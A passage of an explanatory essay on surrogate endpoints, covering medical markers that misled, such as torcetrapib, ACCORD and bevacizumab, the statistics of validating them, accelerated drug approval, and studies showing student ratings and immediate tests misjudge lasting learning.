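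Their own example was a trial of interferon in 190 people who were losing their sight. Patients who had lost at least two lines on an eye chart after six months had nearly 20 times the odds of having lost three lines after a year. Interferon made sight worse, and the early loss explained an estimated 45% of that harm, with an interval from −30% to 435%. So a measure can predict individual patients' outcomes very well even when the data provide almost no evidence about whether it captures the treatment's effect.

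The limits below 0 and above 100% also show that this "proportion" isn't a proportion. When a treatment helps in one way and hurts in another, the remaining effect can be larger than the total effect or have the opposite sign.

### How a surrogate fails

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed the ways a surrogate can fail. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints their diagrams.

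The surrogate may be a harmless symptom of the disease, off the causal path to the outcome. This may be true of extra heartbeats, at least in people who seem healthy. *Premature ventricular contractions* cites a 1992 evidence summary that concluded that the beats do not themselves add to the risk of death and may be a marker of hidden heart disease. If so, suppressing them would leave the disease untreated.

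Or the disease may harm people by several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. Prentice's discussion of tumour shrinkage suggests an example. A treatment might shrink the main tumour, which doctors can measure, but do nothing about cancer that has spread elsewhere, so the patient may not live any longer.

A treatment can also act through a path that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug may shrink the tumour but also poison the patient. Fleming and DeMets also include bypasses that produce a benefit the surrogate doesn't show. Maloney mentions that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently not by suppressing extra beats. Anyone choosing drugs only by how well they suppressed extra beats might have passed over beta blockers.

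The drugs tested in CAST must have done harm by some path other than suppressing the extra beats. If the beats were only a harmless marker, removing them would have left the two groups with equal deaths, but the treated group died more than twice as often. *Electrocardiographic Characteristics, Identification, and Management of Frequent Premature Ventricular Contractions* attributes the deaths to the way this class of drug acts on heart muscle that is scarred or short of blood. Suppressing the beats may even have saved a few patients while the drugs' other effects killed more. CAST measured only the combined effect, which was all that doctors needed to know before prescribing.

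### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst case the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the final outcome, but the treatment makes the final outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy the formal definitions statisticians had proposed by then. An evaluator therefore can't infer the direction of the overall effect from the directions of these two links alone.

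Take an invented drug that raises some substance in the blood by 2 units, where each unit adds 3 months of life. The drug also has a side effect that costs 10 months:

net effect = (2 units × 3 months per unit) − 10 months = −4 months

An evaluator who looks only at the blood test predicts a gain of 6 months. As with the study helper's ratings, checking the correlation won't reveal the mistake. Freedman's proportion explained also takes a strange value here. The total effect is −4 months and the effect at a fixed level of the substance is −10 months, so the proportion is 1 − (−10/−4), or −150%.

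In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate, including whether the treatment might cause harm that bypasses the surrogate, like the side effect above.

The link between the surrogate and the final outcome might also come from a common cause. Suppose patients live 3 months longer for each extra unit of the substance, but only because healthier people produce more of it, and the substance itself shortens life by 1 month per unit. A drug that adds 2 units then shortens life by 2 months, even with no side effects. This is not a paradox on Chen and colleagues' strict wording, because the surrogate does not itself improve the final outcome, but an evaluator who has only correlations can't tell the two cases apart.

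The remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters. Here is another invented drug, with no side effect and no common cause:

| Patients | Change in substance | Months of life per unit | Change in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | +6 units | 0 | 0 months |
| Other half | −2 units | +6 | −12 months |
| Average | +2 units | +3 | −6 months |

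The averages are again 2 units and 3 months per unit, so multiplying them still forecasts a gain of 6 months. The true result is a loss of 6 months, because the drug raises the substance only in people it doesn't help. McKenzie's wage subsidy had a milder form of this problem, because it raised early employment among the women whose early jobs did not lead to later ones.

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", an evaluator can trust the surrogate more. These answers are judgements about how the treatment works, and evaluators can be wrong, as the doctors who prescribed encainide were. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that, unlike the earlier ones, researchers can test on observed data. But anyone can ask the three questions before a trial begins.

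## 1997 to 2026: which medical surrogates held and which misled

An evaluator who can't be sure how a treatment works can also check earlier trials. If many of them measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, the evaluator can see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the final outcome most. This is called *trial-level validation*. The statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a method for it in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues then developed the version that many researchers have followed.

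### Comparing trials instead of patients

In 1998, Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two numbers to replace Freedman's proportion, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* explains. One measures how closely the surrogate and the final outcome are correlated among patients on the same treatment. The other, the *relative effect*, divides the treatment's effect on the final outcome by its effect on the surrogate. If a drug improves some blood marker by 2 units and adds 4 months of life, the relative effect is 2 months per unit. A similar drug that improves the marker by 3 units should then add 6 months, but only if its relative effect is the same, which a trial of the first drug alone can't show.

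Here are five invented trials, each of a different drug and each large enough to ignore chance.

| Trial | Improvement in marker (units) | Life gained (months) | The same gains, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The straight line that best fits the life gained is 2 months per unit. It forecasts gains of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, so it is exactly right for trial 5 and wrong by one month for each of the others. The *trial-level R-squared* compares these misses with how much the drugs differ overall:

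$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared misses}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average gain}} = 1 - \frac{4}{44} = 0.91$$

An R-squared of 1 would mean that the marker predicts every trial's result perfectly, and 0 would mean that it predicts no better than guessing the average of 6 months for every trial. With the rearranged gains, the best line has an R-squared of 0.04, so the marker is almost useless for choosing among those drugs.

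Yet patients with better markers might outlive other patients by the same amount in both cases. The patient-level association compares patients on the same treatment in the same trial, so it misses any benefit or harm that the treatment causes in all of them regardless of their markers. As with the study helper's ratings, a strong patient-level association does not show which treatment is better.

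Real trials are noisier, so analysts usually give larger ones more weight. They also need many trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* puts the minimum at ten. It had only two, both large trials in childhood leukaemia, so it grouped the hospitals by region into 28 units and treated each unit as a small trial. The grouping gives more points for fitting the line but adds no new kinds of treatment. To validate its ratings this way, the company with the AI study helper would need about ten past changes to the helper, each with a randomised comparison and a later exam.

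Statisticians are still checking how well the method works. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that no comprehensive simulation had yet covered yes-or-no surrogates, such as whether a test still finds cancer cells.

### The smallest gain that predicts a benefit

There is no firm rule for how high the R-squared should be. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* rates values above 0.5 as good and above 0.75 as very good. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites an objection by the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues that no real surrogate reaches 1 and no cutoff below 1 is obvious.

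Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse suggested a more practical number in 2006, the *surrogate threshold effect*. It is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which an evaluator can predict that the final outcome will improve at all. For a new drug that improves the marker by $x$ units, the five invented trials give this 95% range for the months of life gained:

$$2x \pm 3.18 \times 1.15 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x-3)^2}{10}}$$

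The 1.15 is roughly how many months a trial's result typically falls from the line, and 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a 95% range with five trials. The square root widens the range because the new drug's result will also fall some distance from the line, and five trials don't fix the line exactly. The square root grows as $x$ moves away from 3 units, the average improvement in the old trials.

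A drug that improves the marker by 1 unit should add 2 months of life, but the range runs from a loss of 2.6 months to a gain of 6.6. At 3 units, the range is a gain of 2 to 10 months. The threshold is about 2.1 units, where the lower end of the range crosses zero. A drug that improves the marker by 1.5 units would look promising, but the evaluator could not say with confidence that it lengthens life. With the rearranged gains, no improvement in the marker would be large enough to support that conclusion.

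The calculation assumes that the new drug resembles the old ones. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) extends the approach to surrogates whose link with the final outcome differs between classes of treatment. For the first drug in a new class, though, there are no earlier trials of that class to learn from.

### Five surrogates that misled

| Surrogate and treatment | Surrogate result | Final result | How the surrogate failed |
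|---|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol, torcetrapib | Up 72.1% after a year | Death rate 58% higher | The drug did harm by another path, still unknown |
| Blood sugar, intensive treatment in the ACCORD trial | 6.4%, against 7.5% with standard treatment | 257 deaths, against 203 | Probably harm by another path; cause unknown |
| Bone density, fluoride | Spine density up 16.1% more than in the control group after four years | Spine fractures not clearly fewer; risk of other fractures 85% higher | The denser bone was not stronger |
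| Haemoglobin, darbepoetin | Treatment aimed for about 13 g/dl | 101 strokes, against 53 on placebo | Unclear; possibly high doses or other effects of the drug |
| Tumour progression, bevacizumab in breast cancer | Delayed by 5.5 months, then by 0.9 to 2.9 months in later trials | No significant gain in survival in four trials | Slower tumour growth did not bring a clear gain in survival |

People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies tried to raise it. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) compared a statin alone with the same statin plus torcetrapib in 15,067 patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL and lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by 24.9%, and both changes predicted fewer heart attacks. Instead, the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with the statin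 alone. There were also about 4 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, and a much smaller trial would probably have missed them.

The drug also raised blood pressure, but ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Blood pressure could still be part of the explanation, since nobody randomised how much each patient's pressure rose. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In 2017, a trial of the related drug anacetrapib found 9% fewer major coronary events, but anacetrapib also lowers LDL. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* discusses whether doctors should think of the class as LDL-lowering drugs.

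The ACCORD trial tested whether people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease should aim for normal blood sugar. The surrogate was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average sugar over two or three months. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more patients were dying on it than on standard treatment (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*). Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together were slightly less common with intensive treatment, 352 against 371, but chance could explain the difference.

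In a second trial, ADVANCE, intensively treated patients also reached a blood sugar reading of 6.4%, but they had 7% fewer deaths than the comparison group, a difference that was not significant. The same reading therefore went with different survival results in the two trials. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares them. Among intensively treated patients, 16.2% had a severe episode of low blood sugar in ACCORD, but only 2.7% did in ADVANCE. These episodes are a plausible explanation for the different survival results, though the trials also differed in other ways.

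Blood sugar was a better guide to other outcomes. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* notes that intensive control reduced damage to small blood vessels in ACCORD, ADVANCE and a third trial. In a British trial of newly diagnosed patients, it also reduced large-vessel disease, but this became clear only in follow-up after the trial ended. An evaluator therefore has to say which final outcome a surrogate stands for, and in which patients.

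The harm from fluoride took years to appear. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pools 11 trials with 1,429 postmenopausal women. After two years, density in the lower spine was 8.1% higher than in the control group, and fractures showed no clear difference. By four years, density had risen further, but the treated women were having more fractures outside the spine. Fluoride adds mostly to the spongy bone inside the vertebrae, and the new bone may be weak. It can also reduce density in the hard bone of the forearm.

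Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and people with kidney disease often have too little. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes*, gave 4,038 such patients either darbepoetin or a placebo. Patients on placebo also received darbepoetin if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dl. Fewer patients needed a transfusion on darbepoetin (297) than on placebo (496), but the drug relieved fatigue only modestly and did not reduce deaths or heart problems.

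In *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease*, all patients took a similar drug and only the hemoglobin target differed. There were 125 deaths, heart attacks, strokes or hospital stays for heart failure among the 715 patients with a target of 13.5 g/dl, and 97 among the 717 with a target of 11.3. Aiming for a higher level of the surrogate made the final outcome worse and did not improve quality of life. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* says it is still unclear whether the higher doses were to blame.

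Bevacizumab (Avastin) is the only drug in the table whose early result shrank when researchers repeated the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against. Approval rested on a trial in which the drug delayed tumour growth or death by 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen life. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), a memo from the FDA's head of cancer drugs, gives one explanation for the shrinkage, which is that this trial had stopped after 65% of the planned events. Early estimates vary more, so the 5.5 months may have been high by chance.

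The FDA also received many testimonials from patients and families who believed the drug had helped them. Pazdur replied that the women took it alongside chemotherapy, so it was very hard to tell outside a controlled trial what the drug itself had done. The trials showed no improvement in symptoms, and the drug killed about 1% of the women who took it. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011, after its advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, as ecancer's *FDA revokes Avastin approval for breast cancer patients* reports.

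### Surrogates that served well

The amount of HIV in the blood, or viral load, has been one of medicine's most useful surrogates. HIV drugs attack the virus that causes the disease, and in the 1990s many patients became ill soon enough for trials to check whether suppressing the virus kept them healthier. In 1997, a US trial found that adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death, and such combinations also suppressed the virus far better. But viral load does not measure side effects. Stavudine helped suppress the virus, but it often damaged nerves and wasted fat under the skin, and in 2009 the World Health Organization advised countries to phase it out.

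Blood pressure is the model case in FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Many trials have shown that lowering systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, reduces strokes. The trials used a range of drugs, which matters because drugs that work in different ways are unlikely to share some other effect that prevents strokes.

Even so, *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* says that its trial-level R-squared for systolic pressure may seem low. It gives more weight to the surrogate threshold effect, which measurement error distorts less. R-squared also depends on how much the trials differ. Removing trials 1 and 5 from the invented example lowers its R-squared from 0.91 to 0.75, although the remaining drugs work as before. If most drugs lower blood pressure by similar amounts, R-squared can be low even when the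 surrogate is sound.

Blood pressure can still fail to show which of two drugs prevents more strokes. In a 2002 trial, losartan and atenolol lowered it by almost the same amount, but the patients on losartan had about a quarter fewer strokes.

The best evidence for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate comes from statins. In pooled trials, they reduce heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth for each millimole per litre reduction in LDL. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes good results from newer drugs that lower LDL in other ways, but not from niacin. Adding niacin to a statin lowered LDL further and raised HDL, but two large trials found no reduction in cardiovascular disease or deaths. Some other effect of niacin may have cancelled the benefit. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, but its results were worse than niacin's.

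So an evaluator can expect a new statin-like drug to prevent heart attacks if it lowers LDL, but the same fall in LDL from a drug that works in a new way is only a good reason to run a trial.

### How regulators grade surrogates

The FDA divides surrogates into three grades according to the evidence for them. *Candidate* surrogates are still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but not enough clinical data. A *validated* surrogate has a clear biological explanation and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Validated surrogates can support ordinary approval, while reasonably likely ones can support *accelerated approval*, which lets patients with serious diseases have a drug while its maker collects more evidence. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a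 surrogate.

Agencies that decide whether to pay for a drug often use a similar ranking. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* places biological plausibility lowest, a patient-level association above it and a trial-level association highest. In practice, agencies often have much less evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. The appraisals involved 37 possible surrogates but reported a measure of association for only 6. In some cases, clinical opinion was the only support for the surrogate.

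New reporting standards are meant to make such gaps visible. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, 2024) modifies nine items of the usual checklist for trial reports and adds two. Researchers who follow it state that the main outcome is a surrogate and justify the choice. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, 2024) is a companion guideline for the plans written before a trial starts. One concern behind it is that trials built around a surrogate may provide too little information about harm. Neither guideline can make a surrogate valid, but they make it harder to present an improved blood test result as evidence of longer life.

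### Approving first and confirming later

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, and cancer drugs account for most of its use. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, according to the American Association for Cancer Research. The study found no such benefit for 19 of the 46, and 7 still had no results.

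The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of them to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence that patients lived longer or better. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) also reports that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22%. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study's five years of approvals.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar pattern in 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30, and the effect on survival remained unknown for the other 33. Survival is a strict test, because patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which hides some of its benefit. But a drug that does not extend life should at least make patients feel better, and trials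 often fail to show that too.

The main defence of accelerated approval is that patients also die when drugs are delayed. Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, received drugs under accelerated approval before regular approval or withdrawal, and that early access gave them 76,164 extra years of life. A rule of always waiting for proof would have lost that gain, which is about five months per person. The estimate depends on a model that extrapolates survival from trials, but it assumes no gain for drugs without survival data, so it isn't obviously too high.

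Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68.4% of the extra years. Nearly half of all the approvals produced none, and four seem to have shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for early access. It reports better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs it covers in solid tumours. However, most of the researchers work for Genentech, the maker of bevacizumab, and outside randomised trials, doctors' choice of who gets a new drug can distort comparisons. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Liu, whose results are less favourable, also considers early access good for patients with unmet medical needs.

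Much of the harm comes from how long a disappointing drug stays in use. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. The FDA converted 102 of them to full approval after a median of 3.1 years, and 30 were withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years. The difference was larger among the breast cancer drugs that Naci and colleagues studied. Drugs that lengthened life took an average of 16.3 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, while those that did not took 36.4 months. As a result, most early users got a drug that did not help them live longer. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 years, or about 19 days each.

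## 2006 to 2019: student ratings and immediate tests against later learning

Teachers and universities also judge teaching by early measures, such as students' performance in class, their end-of-course exam results and their ratings of the teaching. Researchers can check these measures against lasting learning within days or semesters, sooner than they can check the early measures used for cancer drugs. In several careful studies, the early measures ranked teaching methods or teachers in the wrong order.

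### A week later

People's performance during practice, or just after it, is a poor guide to what they will be able to do later. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, showed this with 120 students and two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students read each passage for seven minutes. They then reread one passage for another seven minutes, and for the other they wrote down everything they could remember, without being told what they had missed.

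Five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had tested themselves on. Students who came back after two days recalled more from the self-tested passage, 68% compared with 54% for the reread one. After a week, the figures were 56% and 42%.

In a second experiment, 180 students received one passage and four study periods. Before leaving, they predicted how well they would remember the passage in a week.

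| Four study periods | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week | Expected memory (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, then one self-test | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, then three self-tests | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who only read had gone through the passage about 14 times, against three or four times for those with three self-tests. They were the most confident and did best after five minutes, but by the end of the week they remembered least. (The gap between one self-test and three, 56% against 61%, could be chance.)

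Students took the five-minute test unaided, on a blank sheet, and their scores did not depend on how they felt about the method. Even so, they scored higher with the method that was worse for later learning. An evaluator who tests students without the AI study helper the same evening will therefore avoid mistaking assistance for learning, but could still pick the worse version of the helper.

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls the conditions behind such results *desirable difficulties*. They slow people down during practice but help them remember more later. Examples include self-testing and spreading study over several days instead of cramming. One explanation for the benefit of self-testing is that recalling something, unlike rereading it, practises the skill that a later test needs. Bjork has also suggested that each successful recall creates another route back to the memory. But students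 tend to judge a method by how quickly it produces results, so they prefer rereading. Bjork and Yan (2014) similarly say that learners often misjudge how much they have learned.

Not every difficulty helps learning. Students in these experiments could recall about 70% of a passage on their first attempt, and Roediger and Karpicke suspected that self-testing works best when people succeed that often. The self-testers had also practised the same task as the final test, which probably helped them. But rereaders had an advantage too, because they saw the whole passage again, while self-testers went back over only what they could remember, as *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018) points out.

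### Professors assigned by chance

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied whole university courses rather than two passages over a week. They followed 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The Academy makes every student take about 30 core courses and uses a computer to assign them to professors at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly across classes. To check that the assignment was random, they compared each class with 10,000 simulated ones and found almost no sign that some professors got better students.

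They concentrated on introductory calculus. All its professors taught the same syllabus and gave the same exam. One professor marked the first question for every student, another marked the second, and so on. Professors could not add marks for participation or their own quizzes, so a lenient professor could not raise his own students' results. Afterwards, every student, including those who planned to major in the humanities, had to take nine more courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics. Students were again randomly assigned to professors for these courses.

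The researchers divided each student's mark into parts:

mark = student's background and semester + professor's effect + class effect + individual luck

Background includes admission test scores. The class effect covers anything that helps or hurts one particular class, such as a few disruptive students. Because many professors taught several classes, the researchers could separate what a professor's classes had in common from what was specific to one class. They did this first for calculus marks, then for marks in the later courses, where they attributed any professor effect to the professor who had taught the student calculus.

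They also estimated the effect of professors teaching the second calculus course on students' marks in the first, which those professors could not have influenced. The estimate was almost zero. If strong students had tended to end up with certain professors, it would probably have been further from zero.

Calculus professors did make a difference, though a small one. A student whose professor was one SD better than average at raising calculus marks scored about 0.05 SD higher in calculus. The effect on later courses was about the same size, but it came from different professors. To see how much of a professor's effect on calculus marks carried over, the researchers divided the *covariance* of the two effects, which measures how far they rise and fall together, by the variance of the first, which is its SD squared:

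$$\rho = \frac{-0.0004}{0.0028} = -0.14$$

A value of 1 would mean that the whole gain lasted and 0 that none did. Here the estimate is slightly below zero.

Professors' ranks for calculus marks and for later marks had a correlation of −0.68. Student ratings correlated at 0.36 with a professor's effect on calculus marks and at −0.31 with the effect on later marks. The professor who ranked last for later marks was sixth on ratings and seventh on calculus marks, so a university using either early measure would have considered that professor one of its best teachers.

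Students even misjudged how much they had learned. Professors who scored one point higher on "Amount you learned in the course" had an estimated effect on calculus marks that was 0.59 SD higher and an effect on later marks that was 0.47 SD lower. These are SDs of professors' effects, which are small, so an individual student's later marks would be at most about 0.025 SD lower. By contrast, students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better afterwards.

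### How firm the reversal is

The ranking of individual professors is less reliable than it looks. Suppose a professor taught seven classes of 20 students, which is about the average. With the study's own variances, the share of the differences between such professors' average calculus marks that reflects the professors themselves is

$$\frac{0.0028}{0.0028 + \frac{1}{7}\left(0.0255 + \frac{0.7012}{20}\right)} \approx 0.24$$

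The variation was 0.0255 between classes and 0.7012 between students, so about three quarters of the differences are luck. The researchers allowed for this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, but the lowest-ranked professor may still have been partly unlucky.

The −0.68 is also less certain than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the covariance behind it runs from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Perfect agreement between the two effects would give a covariance of only about 0.0026, so the interval covers everything from complete agreement to complete opposition. The results for ratings are stronger. Higher ratings on all six questions went with lower later marks, three significantly at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. However, the same students answered all six questions, so these are not six independent findings.

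The reversal, if real, has several possible explanations. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have drilled students on it while others spent time on ideas that helped later. Students may also have picked up poor study habits from a professor who made calculus seem easy. Or students with disappointing calculus marks may have worked harder afterwards to make up for them. This last possibility is the most awkward for the study, since the students' own efforts would make a weak professor look good on later marks.

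The Academy is also unusual in that its students pay no fees, have classes of about 20 and must serve as officers after they graduate. In Carrell and West's 2008 working paper, which covers more subjects, professors' effects vary a good deal between them. Across all subjects, ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement, which would make them useless for choosing teachers but not misleading.

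### The same question at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, tested student ratings at Bocconi, a private university in Milan whose graduates mostly enter the ordinary job market. The university randomly assigned students who started in 1998 to a new class for each compulsory course. Classes in the same course had the same syllabus and exam questions. The researchers measured how students from each of 230 classes did in their other compulsory courses from then on, adjusting for class size, student ability, lecture times and known teacher traits.

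In the 2011 version of the study, Braga and colleagues estimated that the average gap between the best and worst teacher of a course was 0.23 standard deviations in students' later marks. They translated this into 160 to 200 euros a year of starting pay. That figure assumes that when a good teacher raises a student's marks, pay rises by as much as the usual correlation between marks and pay would predict. Researchers have since examined this kind of assumption by comparing test scores with adult earnings.

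Teachers who were one SD more effective by this measure received ratings about half an SD lower, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. Teachers who were one SD better at raising marks in their own courses received ratings about a quarter of an SD higher. However, Bocconi teachers marked their own classes' papers and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies, so some of those higher marks may have come from generous marking.

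The researchers explain the result with a simple model of a student's mark:

$$\text{mark} = \mu\, h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x}$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of real teaching, $e$ is the student's effort and $h(e)$ is the mark that effort earns. The rest of the teaching is drill for the exam, which gives everyone the mark $\bar{x}$ without effort. Real teaching produces knowledge that is useful later, but it is hard work for students, especially weaker ones. If students rate a course by how pleasant and rewarding it was, many will prefer the teacher who drills.

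Two further findings fit this account. Ratings were closer to actual effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students. Although the questionnaire covered teaching over the whole course, ratings were also lower on cold and rainy days, so they partly reflect students' mood at the time.

Braga and colleagues also considered whether students work harder after a bad teacher. Adjusting for students' earlier marks hardly changed their estimates of teachers' effects, which makes this explanation less likely. A weakness of the study is that it covered only one year of students. At the Air Force Academy, the effect of a particular class on later marks varied about three times as much as the effect of the professor. At Bocconi, the researchers could adjust for the class differences they had recorded, but some of what they counted as good teaching may have been a good group of students.

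### Feeling taught

An end-of-term rating reflects many things, including the exam and the workload. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues asked students about their learning right after a single physics class at Harvard. They randomly assigned half the students to a polished lecture and half to an active session with group work and instructor feedback. The groups swapped for a later class. Both versions used the same content and handouts.

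After each class, according to the Harvard Gazette, students filled in a survey on how much they thought they had learned and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active sessions. A repeat the next semester gave the same result, and the two rounds involved almost 150 students, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. In interviews, some students called the active sessions "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers thinks students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning less. He told the Harvard Gazette that an amazing lecturer might get "fabulous evaluations" for the same reason.

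But this experiment did not measure lasting learning, because the test came right after the class. It shows that students' feeling of learning can be a misleading guide to what they know that day. If active sessions work like self-testing, their advantage might grow over the following weeks, but checking that would require a later test.

Other students have judged their learning more accurately. Students who tried both methods in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from the active sessions. All of them had already finished a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better at judging their own progress. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) found that a more active workshop was associated with greater knowledge and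 confidence but not with better evaluations. Only 39 students answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in evaluations in either direction.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* agrees with the Harvard result on a larger scale. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Students were not randomly assigned to these courses, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

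### Forty years of argument over ratings

The older case for ratings comes from courses in which many teachers each teach a separate class and all the classes take the same exam. Researchers compare each class's average rating with its average exam mark. This resembles trial-level validation in medicine, with classes in place of trials. Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) pooled 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and exam marks. The correlation was higher when someone outside the course marked the exam, so generous marking can't easily explain it. Universities relied on this result for decades.

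Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, went back to the original studies. Some covered only five classes, yet Cohen had given them as much weight as studies of 75. With five classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with 30 classes 0.36 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to show very large correlations, and several did report values above 0.9. Among the courses in Cohen's analysis with at least 30 classes, the correlation was 0.27.

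Uttl and colleagues then collected 97 studies of their own. Before any correction for missing small studies, the average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.16 or 0.23, depending on how they weighted the studies. The three largest studies, with 190, 119 and 85 classes, found correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. After the correction, Uttl and colleagues found no significant relationship and suggested that universities concerned with learning may want to stop using ratings to measure teaching.

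All of these correlations are with the exam at the end of the same course, which is itself a surrogate for later learning. At the Air Force Academy, higher ratings went with better results on that exam but worse results in later courses. So even if Cohen's 0.43 had been right, it would not have shown that highly rated teachers produce more lasting knowledge. The studies give good reason not to treat ratings as evidence of later learning. Whether choosing the highest-rated teacher does harm is less certain, because the evidence for that comes mainly from two selective institutions.

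### What made the reversal detectable

Carrell and West could detect a conflict that would not show up in ordinary university records, because the Academy assigned students to professors at random. At most universities, students pick their professors, so good later marks may only reflect which students a professor attracts.

Selection bias would have returned if the later courses had been optional. A calculus professor who discouraged weak students from studying engineering would have looked excellent, because only strong students would have gone on to it. The Academy required the later courses, so almost all students had later marks. Some students still left the Academy, but Carrell and West found no evidence that this depended on their calculus professor's experience or rank.

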